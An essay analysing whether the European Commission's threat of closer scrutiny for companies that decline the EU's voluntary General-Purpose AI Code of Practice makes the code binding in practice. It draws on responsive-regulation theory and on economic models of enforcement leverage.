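# Voluntary AI safety codes and the threat of closer scrutiny for companies that refuse to sign

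## What signing or refusing the EU's AI code means for a company

A voluntary safety code is a document of detailed measures that companies may sign to show that they meet the more general duties in a law. On 10 July 2025, the European Union published one for general-purpose AI models, the broadly capable models behind services such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Signing is optional, but the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has warned that companies that refuse may get more questions and more demands for access to their models than those that sign. Questioning or inspecting companies more often or more deeply because they refused is called *differential scrutiny*. The question is whether the threat of it makes the code binding in practice, with companies following the code because refusing would be more burdensome.

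The threat of closer scrutiny is effective at getting companies to sign voluntary codes. Whether it makes them safer is less certain, and seems to depend on how closely the regulator keeps monitoring them after they sign. Some companies respond by refusing to sign or by threatening to leave, and courts have sometimes stopped regulators from threatening closer scrutiny. It is too early to say how much of this applies to AI, because the Commission has had the power to enforce its rules for AI models only since August 2026.

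### The duties and the code

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places its duties on a model's *provider*, the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A Californian or Chinese company is a provider if it offers its model in the EU. As a rule of thumb, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the law's scope, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video.

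Article 53 of the Act requires every such provider to keep technical documentation of its model, including how it trained and tested the model, and to give this on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. The provider must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Companies that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from keeping the technical documentation and from informing companies that build on the model, unless the model carries "systemic risk".

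Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. The law presumes that a model poses such risk once its training uses more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the general threshold. Article 55 places heavier duties on providers of these models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). They must also assess and reduce the risks it poses at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure.

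Most of these duties are broad. Article 55, for example, calls for "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", and engineers could reasonably disagree about what is adequate. The code is meant to settle such disagreements in advance. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the code, thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which involved three rounds of consultation and more than 1,400 participants. The Transparency and Copyright chapters set out ways to meet Article 53, including a ready-made form for documenting a model. The Safety and Security chapter does the same for Article 55, so it is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

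Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act let a provider rely on a code to show compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, an official technical specification. A provider that uses neither a code nor a standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. A company can therefore refuse to sign without breaking the law. Signing brings no legal presumption of conformity, as a harmonised standard would, and a signatory can still infringe the Act.

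### What a signatory gets

The main benefit of signing is a narrower inspection. In its guidelines for providers, the European Commission (2025) committed to focusing its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the code. An official can therefore check a signatory against a list of measures both sides already know, instead of having to judge whether the company's own safeguards satisfy the law. The Commission also promises signatories "increased trust", which is harder to value.

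Another benefit of signing has already lapsed. For the year from 2 August 2025, the Commission promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every measure as acting in good faith. In its FAQ for companies thinking of signing, it wrote that it would "not necessarily" consider them to have broken their commitments. Its general questions and answers on the code omit that qualifier and add that the Commission will not reproach them for violating the Act. The promise mattered less than it might seem, because the Commission could not fine any company that year, whether or not it had signed. But the Commission also offered to collaborate closely with signatories so that their new models would reach the EU market without delay.

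Article 101 of the Act obliges the Commission to take commitments made in a code into account when it sets a fine. In its guidelines, the Commission says only that it "may" treat commitments as a mitigating factor, and it means commitments that a company has implemented, so a company that signs and does nothing should probably expect no reduction. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported a simpler expectation in the trade, that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

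A company that signs may withdraw its signature at any time. It may also opt out of a chapter, in which case it loses the benefits for that chapter only.

### What a holdout faces

A holdout is a company that could sign the code but has declined to sign all or part of it. The Commission describes how it will treat holdouts in its FAQ on signing, and its guidelines use almost the same wording. Holdouts must show by other adequate means that they comply with the Act, and must report their measures to the AI Office. The Commission expects them to explain how those measures satisfy the Act, and suggests a gap analysis that compares their measures with those in the code. Holdouts "may also be subject to a larger number of requests for information", and to more requests for access so that the AI Office can evaluate the model, throughout the model's life cycle.

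The gap analysis is only a suggestion, but it is awkward for a company that objects to the code. The company has to go through the code measure by measure and account for each one it does not follow. This involves much of the work of signing without the benefits, and it means the company is still judged against a code it rejected. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page that accompanies the full guidelines, also tells companies that have not signed to submit their reports through the same secure platform that signatories use to file the safety frameworks and model reports required by the code.

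The Commission says it will typically need more detail from companies that refuse to sign, including about changes to a model over its lifetime, because its officials will know less about how those companies meet their duties. On this account, the extra requests make up for what a company would have disclosed by following the code and are not a penalty.

The Commission's explanation is plausible, because a regulator has more to ask about safeguards it doesn't know. But a company that refused to sign and sent in a full, clear gap analysis would leave the AI Office knowing almost as much about it as about a signatory. By the Commission's own reasoning, that company should get few extra requests. If it got many anyway, the explanation would become less convincing.

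The threat is also softly worded. The Commission doesn't say how many requests a company would receive, how often they would come, or what would prompt them. Kroet put it more firmly in the Euronews article *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, writing that companies outside the code "will face more inspections". A company deciding whether to sign has to guess how much more scrutiny the AI Office would apply if it refused.

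### The powers behind the threat

The guess matters because the Commission has powers over every provider, signatory or not. Under Article 91 it may demand the documentation that the Act requires and any additional information necessary to assess compliance. Its formal request must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

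Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, either to investigate systemic risks or to check compliance when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and may request access to the model through an API (the interface other software uses to call the model) or other technical means, including source code.

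Under Article 93 the Commission may ask a provider to take steps to comply, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern about it. It may also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can back these requests with fines under Article 101 of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €100 billion in turnover could be fined up to €3 billion.

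Under these articles, a company can be fined for ignoring a request for information or answering it misleadingly, even if its model breaks no other rule. Each additional request therefore adds some legal risk to the cost of staff and lawyers. The AI Office may evaluate a model for compliance only when the written information is insufficient, so a company that refuses to sign and whose safeguards are hard to understand is more likely to have to open its model to outside testers.

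The rules took effect in stages. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released in the EU from that day on, and models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, began on 2 August 2026. The Commission asked existing providers to sign the code before 1 August 2025, a year before it could enforce anything against them, so the companies that signed that summer were responding to expected scrutiny that none had yet experienced.

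### Who signed and who did not

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission lists signatories on its web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which it updates as signatures come in. In September 2026 the page listed 21. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI of France, Aleph Alpha of Germany and Cohere of Canada were on both the original list and the 2026 one. The three new names were AI Studio Delta, LINAGORA and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs.

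Eight names had gone from the list, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing. The fall from 26 to 21 signatories probably isn't an exodus, since none of the eight is a leading model developer and some may never have provided a general-purpose model. It is unclear whether they withdrew or the AI Office removed them.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the Safety and Security chapter only. It must therefore show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties, which makes it a signatory for one chapter and a holdout for the other two. Meta refused the whole code in July 2025, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that go beyond the Act, and it was still missing from the list in September 2026. Its objection was evidently to this code and not to EU codes as such, since by August 2026 it had accepted a separate one on the transparency of AI-generated content,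 as De Biase (2026), in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, reported. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list either. Absence is weaker evidence than refusal, though. Meta announced a decision, whereas a company can also stay off the list because it never made one, or because it cares little about its European business.

Companies also sign codes that no regulator enforces. In July 2023 seven American developers, including Meta, gave the White House voluntary commitments on testing and security. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. No regulator was empowered to check either set of promises. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pact on independent audits and internal controls,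 which *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes as part of a self-regulatory framework. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Meta's chief executive wrote the draft and that Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign. In November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, promising shutdown mechanisms. The French group CeSIA complained that the call lacked a means of enforcement, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Meta's choices may suggest that it signs only codes nobody will inspect, but Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU code and not the White House pact, so a preference for unenforced codes cannot explain every company's choices.

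### Four tests of "binding in effect"

Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission in 2025 of forcing American companies to sign. The Commission says the code is voluntary and imposes no obligations. Each side has a point, since no law requires companies to sign, but refusing has disadvantages. The disagreement is easier to assess as four questions, because each requires different evidence.

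1. *Do companies sign?* The comparison that matters is with what they would have signed anyway. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft all made safety pledges in 2023 with no inspector in sight, so their names on the EU list reveal little by themselves about the force of the threat.
2. *Do they do more?* This concerns safety effort: what a company spends and does to reduce risk, as distinct from what it signs or reports. A company whose practice already matched the code can sign it and change nothing. Another can sign it, change nothing, and hope that nobody checks.
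3. *Do they stay?* A company can withdraw its signature, or it can keep its models out of the EU altogether. Withdrawal leaves it under the same legal duties as before, with a greater chance of questions. Leaving the market takes its models out of the AI Office's reach, which is worse if the company was one that most needed watching.
4. *Do courts allow it?* A threat that a court strikes down will not move companies for long. The guidelines in which the Commission makes this one are not binding law, and the Commission itself acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

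The answers may differ, since nearly every company might sign a code that changes nobody's conduct, and a threat that did change conduct might still be unlawful. For anyone concerned about the risk from AI, companies' safety efforts should matter most, because signing alone doesn't make a model safer. Direct evidence about AI companies is also scarcest on this question, so much of the argument relies on older cases from factories and polluting plants, where inspectors have treated companies unequally for decades.

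## The view that the threat binds: responsive regulation

The best argument that a threat of closer inspection can make a voluntary code binding comes from responsive regulation, the theory that regulators should start with persuasion and become tougher or gentler depending on how a company behaves. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gave the theory its standard form. It argues that persuasion works best when a company knows what will follow if persuasion fails. It rejects both the view that companies obey only when they face tough sanctions and the view that gentle persuasion is enough. If the theory is right, a code can be optional in law and still bind nearly everyone, and the regulator may seldom have to punish anybody.

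### Why persuasion needs a threat behind it

Much of the evidence in the book comes from Braithwaite's fieldwork in nursing homes, coal mines and pharmaceutical companies, where he interviewed managers and watched inspections. Some managers cared only about money, while others did expensive things for their residents even though nobody would have punished them for not doing so. The same person often put profit first on one occasion and duty first on another. A regulator that relies on persuasion alone will therefore fail when managers put profit first. One that mostly punishes will offend managers who were trying to comply, and its inspectors will spend time in court that they could have spent inspecting mines.

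Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, based on his experience of American price controls in the Second World War. He thought that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would obey too, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible. The estimate is an administrator's impression, not a measurement, but it explains why a threat that directly affects few companies might still influence most of them.

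Companies are also divided internally. One nursing home administrator said of the inspectors, "Without them we'd have no power with the proprietor." Safety managers at coal mines privately asked inspectors to insist on repairs that head office had refused to pay for. Ayres and Braithwaite think regulators achieve more by strengthening such people than by punishing offenders. At an AI developer, safety staff who want another month of testing could similarly point to a code the company has signed and an AI Office that will ask about it. Strengthening their position is probably the most promising way for a threat to increase safety effort, because they already know where the problems are.

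The book's rule for when to get tough is *tit-for-tat*. The political scientist John Scholz had modelled enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating the other but both end up worse off if both cheat. The company chooses to comply or evade, and the regulator chooses to be lenient or strict. Under tit-for-tat, the regulator starts out lenient, turns strict as soon as the company evades, and becomes lenient again once the company complies. Evasion therefore benefits the company for only one round, and the return to leniency gives it a reason to reform. Economists have modelled a related arrangement, in which regulators move companies between lightly and heavily inspected groups based on their records.

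Scholz's case for tit-for-tat assumed that companies care only about profit. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the strategy also suits companies that want to behave well, since the regulator treats them with respect unless they cheat. They think the main reason to trust the strategy is that two very different accounts of motivation support it.

### The enforcement pyramid

A regulator needs more than one sanction to respond in proportion. Ayres and Braithwaite arrange the options in an *enforcement pyramid*. Persuasion forms the wide base, where most regulation takes place. If persuasion fails, the regulator sends a warning letter. After that it can impose a civil fine, then bring a criminal prosecution, then suspend the company's licence, and at the top revoke it. Each level is narrower than the one below because the regulator should need it less often. Ayres and Braithwaite offer these six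 levels as an example and expect the levels to vary by industry.

The middle levels matter because a regulator often cannot use a drastic power. If an agency can do nothing to a television station except take it off the air, it will let most offences pass, and the station knows this. The middle levels also discourage stalling. A company that faces the same penalty now or later gains by negotiating, because it puts off the cost of complying. Ayres and Braithwaite would remove that advantage with rising penalties and more frequent inspections. Their theory therefore already includes closer scrutiny as a response to companies that resist.

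Regulators should rarely use the severe sanction at the top. Braithwaite and his colleagues had classified 96 Australian regulators by how they enforced the law, and found a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. The central bank, for example, could take over a commercial bank, but it got its way through quiet pressure. Ayres and Braithwaite call such agencies "benign big guns" and suggest that they could be gentle because their powers were so large. They concede that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than others. A regulator may also never use its powers because it is too close to the industry.

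Ayres and Braithwaite want the threat kept in the background, where it is "threatening but never threatened", so that a willing company can feel trusted. By that reasoning, it would be a strength that the Commission says only that companies that refuse to sign "may" get more requests. But they also want regulators to make clear in advance that they are willing to escalate, and a company that doubts the extra requests will come has little reason to sign.

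### Rules that companies write and the state enforces

Ayres and Braithwaite propose *enforced self-regulation*, a middle course between leaving an industry to govern itself and dictating its rules in detail. Each company writes rules for its own circumstances, and the regulator approves them or sends them back as too weak. The company runs its own compliance unit, which government inspectors audit, and breaking the company's own rules is an offence. If managers overrule the compliance director, the director must tell the regulator.

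American coal mining already had part of this system. Mine operators could submit their own roof-support plans, which the government approved and enforced. After a roof fall killed a miner, a court sentenced an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company to 60 days in prison for departing from an approved plan. Ayres and Braithwaite knew of no other executive imprisoned for breaking privately written rules. They expected such rules to fit each company better and to keep up with changing technology, which is also the usual argument for AI codes.

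The EU code only partly matches this model. The OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) describes it as "co-regulatory", a term Ayres and Braithwaite use for rules covering a whole industry under government oversight. But the Safety and Security chapter has each signatory write its own safety framework, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the code leaves providers considerable discretion over how to comply.

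California's SB 53, a law for developers of the most advanced models, is closer to enforced self-regulation in one respect. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that each large developer must write, carry out and publish a safety framework, with penalties for violations. However, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says the law has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions. In Ayres and Braithwaite's model, by contrast, inspectors would audit the company's compliance unit.

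Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that, under enforced self-regulation, a company that writes no rules of its own could fall under standard ones by default, and that the regulator could make these unattractive to give companies a reason to write their own. Closer scrutiny of companies that refuse to sign a safety code could work in a similar way, since they could avoid it by signing.

### The AI Office's powers as a pyramid

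The powers that the AI Act gives the Commission can be arranged as a pyramid, though the Act never uses that term. Dialogue is the base. The AI Office can talk to a provider informally, or open a structured dialogue before it makes a formal demand. If the theory is right, most cases should end there. The next levels are requests for information, evaluations of the model, corrective measures and fines, in that order, and the top level is restriction or withdrawal from the market. The Commission can choose any fine up to the legal maximum, so fines alone can vary widely in severity. The Commission doesn't have to go through the levels in order, but it does have the middle ones that the television regulator lacked.

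Differential scrutiny affects the two levels just above dialogue, so a company that refused to sign would get formal questions where a signatory might get a conversation. Supporters of the view that the threat binds would say that this is enough, because a company can plan for a known list of measures but not for an unknown number of questions. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, argues that the EU's influence lies in making compliance the easiest option. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) calls the code "a powerful incentive" towards safer practice. Both appeared before the Commission could enforce anything, so they are predictions about how companies will respond.

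### Refusing to sign is not misconduct

The trigger for tougher treatment fits the theory less well. In tit-for-tat, the regulator gets tough after a company cheats, but declining an optional code is not cheating, because the Act gives companies that choice. A regulator that gets tougher because of the refusal alone makes the first hostile move, which tit-for-tat rules out, and risks the resentment that Ayres and Braithwaite warn about.

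Other models of escalation for AI also depend on conduct or results. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) quotes a British information rights regulator's policy of giving credit to organisations that report their own failures, cooperate in resolving them and can show strong internal accountability. A company could do all or none of these things whether or not it had signed a code. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a computer simulation of the AI market, includes a regulator that can ask for voluntary pledges, publish warnings, require disclosure, order audits or impose penalties. In one version, the regulator must wait three months before asking for pledges again and ten months before imposing another penalty, so it uses severe measures less often, as in an enforcement pyramid. It acts according to thresholds for the rate of incidents.

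A defender of the threat can reply that regulators ask extra questions by default when nobody has agreed a company's safeguards in advance, so the questions are not a punishment. Ayres and Braithwaite say that when default rules protect people with little power, the regulator should look harder at a company's reasons for departing from them. If the code is the default, this would justify asking a company that won't sign to defend its alternative in detail.

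Responsive regulation doesn't justify treating the holdout worse forever. Under enforced self-regulation, a company writes its own rules and submits them for approval. A holdout that sends in a complete account of its own safeguards does much the same, arguably more closely than a signatory that adopts a common text. Once the AI Office has accepted those safeguards, the theory gives little reason to keep asking the holdout more questions than anyone else.

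How much extra scrutiny is reasonable depends on the reason for it. The reason the Commission gives is that its officials know less about companies that refuse to sign. This justifies only the questions, and if necessary the tests, that would supply the missing information. It would equally justify questioning a signatory whose safety framework is vague.

A different reason for closer scrutiny would be that companies that refuse to sign are more likely to be unsafe. This would justify far more scrutiny, including regular testing of a holdout with perfect paperwork, since its practice might be worse than its documents. But the AI Office would need evidence that refusal predicts poor safety, and so few leading developers have refused that there is little evidence either way. Meta is the clearest holdout, yet *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated its approach to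 modelling risks the best of the companies it compared, and its risk analysis and evaluation second, 1% behind OpenAI. The paper also praised Meta's commitment to halt development until it had sufficient controls in place.

Those ratings cover only what Meta has published, not what it does, and one company is not enough to settle the matter. But they make it unsafe to assume that a company is careless because it refuses to sign. It also matters which part of the code a company refuses. xAI refused only the parts on transparency and copyright, which is a reason to ask about its documentation and training data but hardly a reason to test its models for dangerous capabilities.

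Braithwaite (2002) argues in *Rewards and Regulation* that punishment is more useful than reward in regulation, because companies tend to play games with regulators to get what they want. Companies could easily game an offer of lighter inspection in return for signing, since signing takes little effort if nobody checks whether they follow the code.

### Where critics expect the pyramid to fail

In *Really Responsive Regulation*, the law professors Baldwin and Black (2008) accept that the pyramid improved on a simple choice between punishment and persuasion. They drew on fifty interviews in the British environment department about seven areas of enforcement, from fishing to pesticides, and found that the theory left out much of what makes enforcement hard.

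One objection to responsive regulation is that escalating enforcement one level at a time may be too slow for catastrophic risks. This matters for AI because the code's safety chapter deals with large-scale harm. Defenders reply that regulators should start with persuasion where possible, since companies comply more willingly when they think the regulator is fair. The EU's powers also partly answer the objection, because the AI Office can evaluate a model for systemic risk without first finding the company's paperwork unsatisfactory.

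Baldwin and Black also point out that a regulator may find it hard to become friendly again after punishing a company. Ayres and Braithwaite recognise the difficulty, and their strategy depends on the regulator forgiving companies that reform. For the AI Office, this would mean treating a company that signs late like any other signatory as soon as it signs.

A harder problem is that many companies respond more to their competitors, or to the culture of their industry, than to their regulator. An AI developer that fears losing customers to a rival's new model may accept a few dozen extra questions in order to release its own on time. For companies that cannot be deterred, Ayres and Braithwaite would have the regulator stop the activity altogether. The Commission could try this by having a model withdrawn, but only from the European market.

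Baldwin and Black's fishing example also shows that the pyramid helps officials deal with known offenders but offers little help in finding them. British officials could inspect only a tiny share of boats and had no idea how many offences they missed. The quota system relied on crews to report their own catches, and under-reporting was extensive. The AI Office also depends heavily on what companies tell it. If it concentrates on holdouts, it may overlook a signatory that files misleading reports.

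Baldwin and Black conclude that regulators should respond not only to a company's compliance record but also to how the company thinks, the institutions around the regulator, how different enforcement tools interact, how well the whole system is working, and changes in any of these. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) recommends Black's related list of tasks for AI regulators, which includes detecting violations, checking whether enforcement works, and changing it if it doesn't. It leaves the detailed application to later work. For the EU code, regulators could usefully check whether an hour spent questioning holdouts uncovers more problems than an hour spent on signatories.

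Tit-for-tat also needs repeated contact, since a company that will never meet the regulator again has no reason to cooperate. Frontier AI meets this condition well because a handful of companies release model after model. Staffing is a greater worry, and interface, a European think tank, lists building up the AI Office's capacity among the tasks still ahead. An example in Ayres and Braithwaite's own book shows how a shortage of inspectors can leave those who stay out of a voluntary scheme with less scrutiny than those who join. In 1968 the American association of securities dealers inspected 45% of its members, while a year later government inspectors reached only 5.5% of the dealers who had stayed outside the association.

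Powerful companies are an even harder case. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that a regulator with large, untested powers can lose its authority the first time it loses in court or gives in to political pressure. They cite Keith Hawkins's study of British water pollution inspectors, who described prosecution as a terrible fate even though the fines were tiny. A bluff like this works until a company decides to fight. AI developers can afford to fight, and the American ones may have their government's support. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* adds that regulators struggle to justify heavy penalties for isolated failures, because even good governance cannot eliminate risk. This would make the upper levels of the pyramid harder to use even against a weak company.

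Braithwaite later proposed that a regulator too weak to act alone against powerful corporations should bring in more and more allies, an approach he calls networked escalation. The AI Office might turn to national regulators, independent researchers or campaign groups. These allies could make up for a shortage of staff or expertise, but they would do less to help the Commission resist pressure from Washington.

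### A test on Australian businesses

Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, point out that researchers had built the theory on plenty of fieldwork but had rarely tested it as a whole. They measured how Australian businesses perceived their treatment by an enforcement agency during an investigation, including how the agency reacted to their actions and how they reacted in turn. They tested two versions of the theory, a tit-for-tat version and one based on restorative justice, which emphasises respectful dialogue and repairing the harm.

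They found little evidence that tit-for-tat was happening. Where it did happen, there was a small amount of evidence that it changed what businesses did, and none that it changed their attitudes. They found clearer evidence that the restorative approach improved attitudes, but no effect on behaviour.

Tit-for-tat is rare, so the theory has hardly been tested and can't be said to have failed. The study also relied on businesses' perceptions, and it covered businesses already under investigation, so it cannot show whether a threat persuades other companies to sign a code. Still, it only weakly supports the claim that escalation makes companies behave better.

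In a related article on Australia's competition regulator, Parker and Nielsen found that businesses that saw the regulator as a threat managed compliance somewhat better. Businesses that saw it as both strong and fair also had better attitudes, but they were a minority. If the same holds for AI, the AI Office has a practical reason to make sure it can explain each extra question it asks a holdout. Its threat will probably work better if companies think the extra scrutiny is deserved.

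A company that changes its behaviour without being convinced it should may change only what the regulator can see. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of research, warns of companies adopting review processes and documentation that satisfy regulators but leave the underlying risks unchanged. It suggests that this may already be starting in AI.

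## How unequal inspection gives a regulator leverage

A company that cares only about money can still have good reason to obey a weak regulator. Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that a regulator who inspects some companies more closely than others can get more compliance than its fines alone would produce. Economists call the extra compliance *leverage*. Closer scrutiny of companies that refuse to sign a safety code looks like an application of the same idea, but differs from Harrington's scheme in one respect that matters a great deal for safety.

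### Rare inspections and small fines

Economists usually treat a fine as a cost of doing business. Heyes (2000) explains in *Implementing Environmental Regulation* that, on this view, a company complies only if complying costs no more than the fine multiplied by the chance of an inspection. If compliance costs €100,000 a year and an inspector comes one year in ten, the fine must be at least €1 million. Harrington was puzzled that American pollution inspectors rarely visited companies or fined them, yet the companies seemed to comply much of the time.

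Regulators often cannot solve the problem by raising fines. Many American states capped penalties for environmental violations, for example at $5,000 a day. Harrington thought there was also a political limit, because "severe but rarely used penalties might seem capricious and unfair". A regulator also cannot collect more than a company owns. Heyes cites American evidence that large corporations therefore put their riskiest work into subsidiaries with few assets.

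The puzzle may be smaller than it looks, since agencies tend to count a plant as compliant until they prove otherwise. Heyes cites a 1979 estimate by the General Accounting Office, the US government's auditor, that only 3% of the sites listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. An early White House study found 65% of industrial sources in violation, but only 11% of the time and with emissions about 10% over the limit. If those figures are roughly right, companies often broke the rules for short periods.

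In *Regulatory dealing* (1999), Heyes and Rickman suggest that compliance may also be high because a regulator overlooks violations in some places in return for better compliance elsewhere. Harrington's explanation is more useful for thinking about a safety code because it depends on dividing companies into two groups.

### Harrington's two groups

In the model, an inspector visits each company in group 1 with a low probability, *p₁*, in each period, and the fine for a violation is *F₁*. Companies in group 2 face a higher probability of inspection, *p₂*, and a larger fine, *F₂*. Complying costs a company *c* per period in either group. If an inspector catches a company violating in group 1, the regulator moves it to group 2. If an inspector finds a company complying in group 2, the regulator returns it to group 1 with probability *u*. A company that gets no visit stays in its group.

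A company in group 2 that violates expects to pay *p₂F₂* in fines this period and has no chance of returning to group 1. If it complies, it pays *c* but has a chance *p₂u* of returning. Complying can therefore be worthwhile even when *c* is larger than *p₂F₂*, if returning to group 1 is valuable enough.

The value of release can be worked out for a company that is just undecided about whether to comply in group 2. Being in group 1 saves it *p₂F₂ − p₁F₁* in expected fines each period. The saving continues until an inspector catches it violating in group 1, which happens with probability *p₁* per period. Companies also value future money less than present money, so a euro next period is worth only *β* euros today, where *β* is less than 1. Adding up the savings over time gives

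value of release = (*p₂F₂ − p₁F₁*) / (1 − *β*(1 − *p₁*)).

The company complies in group 2 if its cost is no greater than the expected fine plus the discounted chance of release multiplied by that value:

*c* ≤ *p₂F₂* + *βup₂* × (value of release).

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model with *p₁* at 0.2, *F₁* at 50, *p₂* at 0.5, *F₂* at 300 and *β* at 0.9. The expected fine is then 10 in group 1 and 150 in group 2, and release is worth 500. If *u* is 0.9, a company in group 2 will comply at any cost up to 352.5, more than twice the expected fine. If *u* is 0.1, it will comply only at costs up to 172.5. A company with a compliance cost of 200 would therefore comply when *u* is 0.9 but violate when it is 0.1.

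Companies with costs below *p₁F₁* comply in both groups, and those with very high costs never comply. Companies with costs in between comply in group 2 and violate as soon as they return to group 1. Cason and Gangadharan call this ironic, because the companies in good standing with the regulator are the ones cheating. In their example, the company with a cost of 200 would spend about 69% of its time in group 1, violating throughout.

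Keeping companies in group 2 for longer would increase compliance, but only up to a point. *Gains, Claims and Pains* (Cohen 2007), an undergraduate thesis on workplace safety, shows that a low chance of release makes some companies give up on complying altogether. The best release probability depends on how costs vary between companies and how much each values the future, and a regulator may know little about either.

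### Later corrections

Cohen also finds that companies in financial distress are more likely to violate, because they care less about future inspections. If *β* is zero, release has no present value and the leverage disappears. An AI developer that expects a rival to overtake it within months may be similarly impatient, even if it has plenty of money, and the threat of four years of questions could matter less to it than a launch date next month.

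Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, points out a more serious limitation: unequal inspection helps a regulator that accepts compliance some of the time, but gives no advantage if the goal is full compliance. A company that always complies bears the same cost in both groups, so the threat of group 2 gives it no extra reason to comply in group 1. To make it comply there, the regulator must raise the expected fine in group 1 to at least the cost of compliance, just as it would with only one group.

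Partial compliance may be acceptable for ordinary pollution. Friesen suggests that a regulator would want much higher compliance for toxic substances, and the same is presumably true of the large-scale dangers covered by the AI code's safety chapter. A developer that tests two of its three most capable models has complied most of the time, but the untested model could still cause large-scale harm.

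Friesen also found a cheaper version of Harrington's scheme. The regulator never inspects group 1. It moves companies into group 2 at random and moves them back as soon as an inspection finds them complying. This works only if compliance is fairly cheap relative to the largest possible fine and the regulator isn't aiming for a very high compliance rate. But random selection might still be useful for a safety code. Each year, the AI Office could choose a few signatories at random and examine them as closely as it examines holdouts, so that no signatory could be sure of avoiding close scrutiny.

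Harrington assumed that all companies are alike and that the regulator knows what compliance costs them. Raymond (1999), in a paper that reuses the title *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that Harrington's results may not hold without those assumptions. The assumptions are especially doubtful for AI, where the cost of a safety measure might include delaying a release, and only the company knows how much a delay would harm it.

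Unequal inspection can also be wasteful. Friesen cites Harford and Harrington's objection that two companies with identical costs end up controlling their pollution by different amounts, depending on which group each is in, which makes pollution control more expensive overall. But Garvie and Keeler (1994), in *Incomplete enforcement with endogenous regulatory choice*, found that a regulator with limited powers should, in most circumstances, devote more of its resources to companies that find compliance expensive. This finding supports watching holdouts more closely if they refuse to sign a code mainly because following it would be expensive for them, but not if they refuse on legal grounds.

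Inspectors also make mistakes, and Harford (1991), in *Measurement error and state-dependent pollution control enforcement*, extended the model to cover errors that put companies in the wrong group. Cason and Gangadharan describe a harsher scheme, due to Greenberg, which adds a third group for habitual offenders and never lets a company leave it. The scheme can reduce violations sharply, but if inspectors sometimes mistake a compliant company for a violator, every company eventually ends up in the third group. An AI Office that never relaxed its scrutiny of a holdout would face a milder form of the same problem, because it could not correct a mistaken suspicion.

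Finally, companies can respond to inspection by becoming harder to inspect, or by spending money on lawyers instead of compliance. Heyes gives the example of a factory that builds clean but useless sections so that an inspector is less likely to find the dirty one. In his own model, more frequent inspections encourage such concealment, whereas more thorough inspections encourage companies to choose technology that is easier to examine. For the AI Office, this favours a few thorough inquiries over many routine ones, although the Commission has warned holdouts more about the number of requests than about their depth.

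### Leaving the watched group by signing

In Harrington's model, a company leaves the closely watched group only after an inspector has found it complying. Under a voluntary code, it leaves by signing, perhaps before the regulator knows anything about its conduct. Regulators have made similar offers before. For example, the American workplace-safety agency offered employers a lower chance of inspection if they joined a programme.

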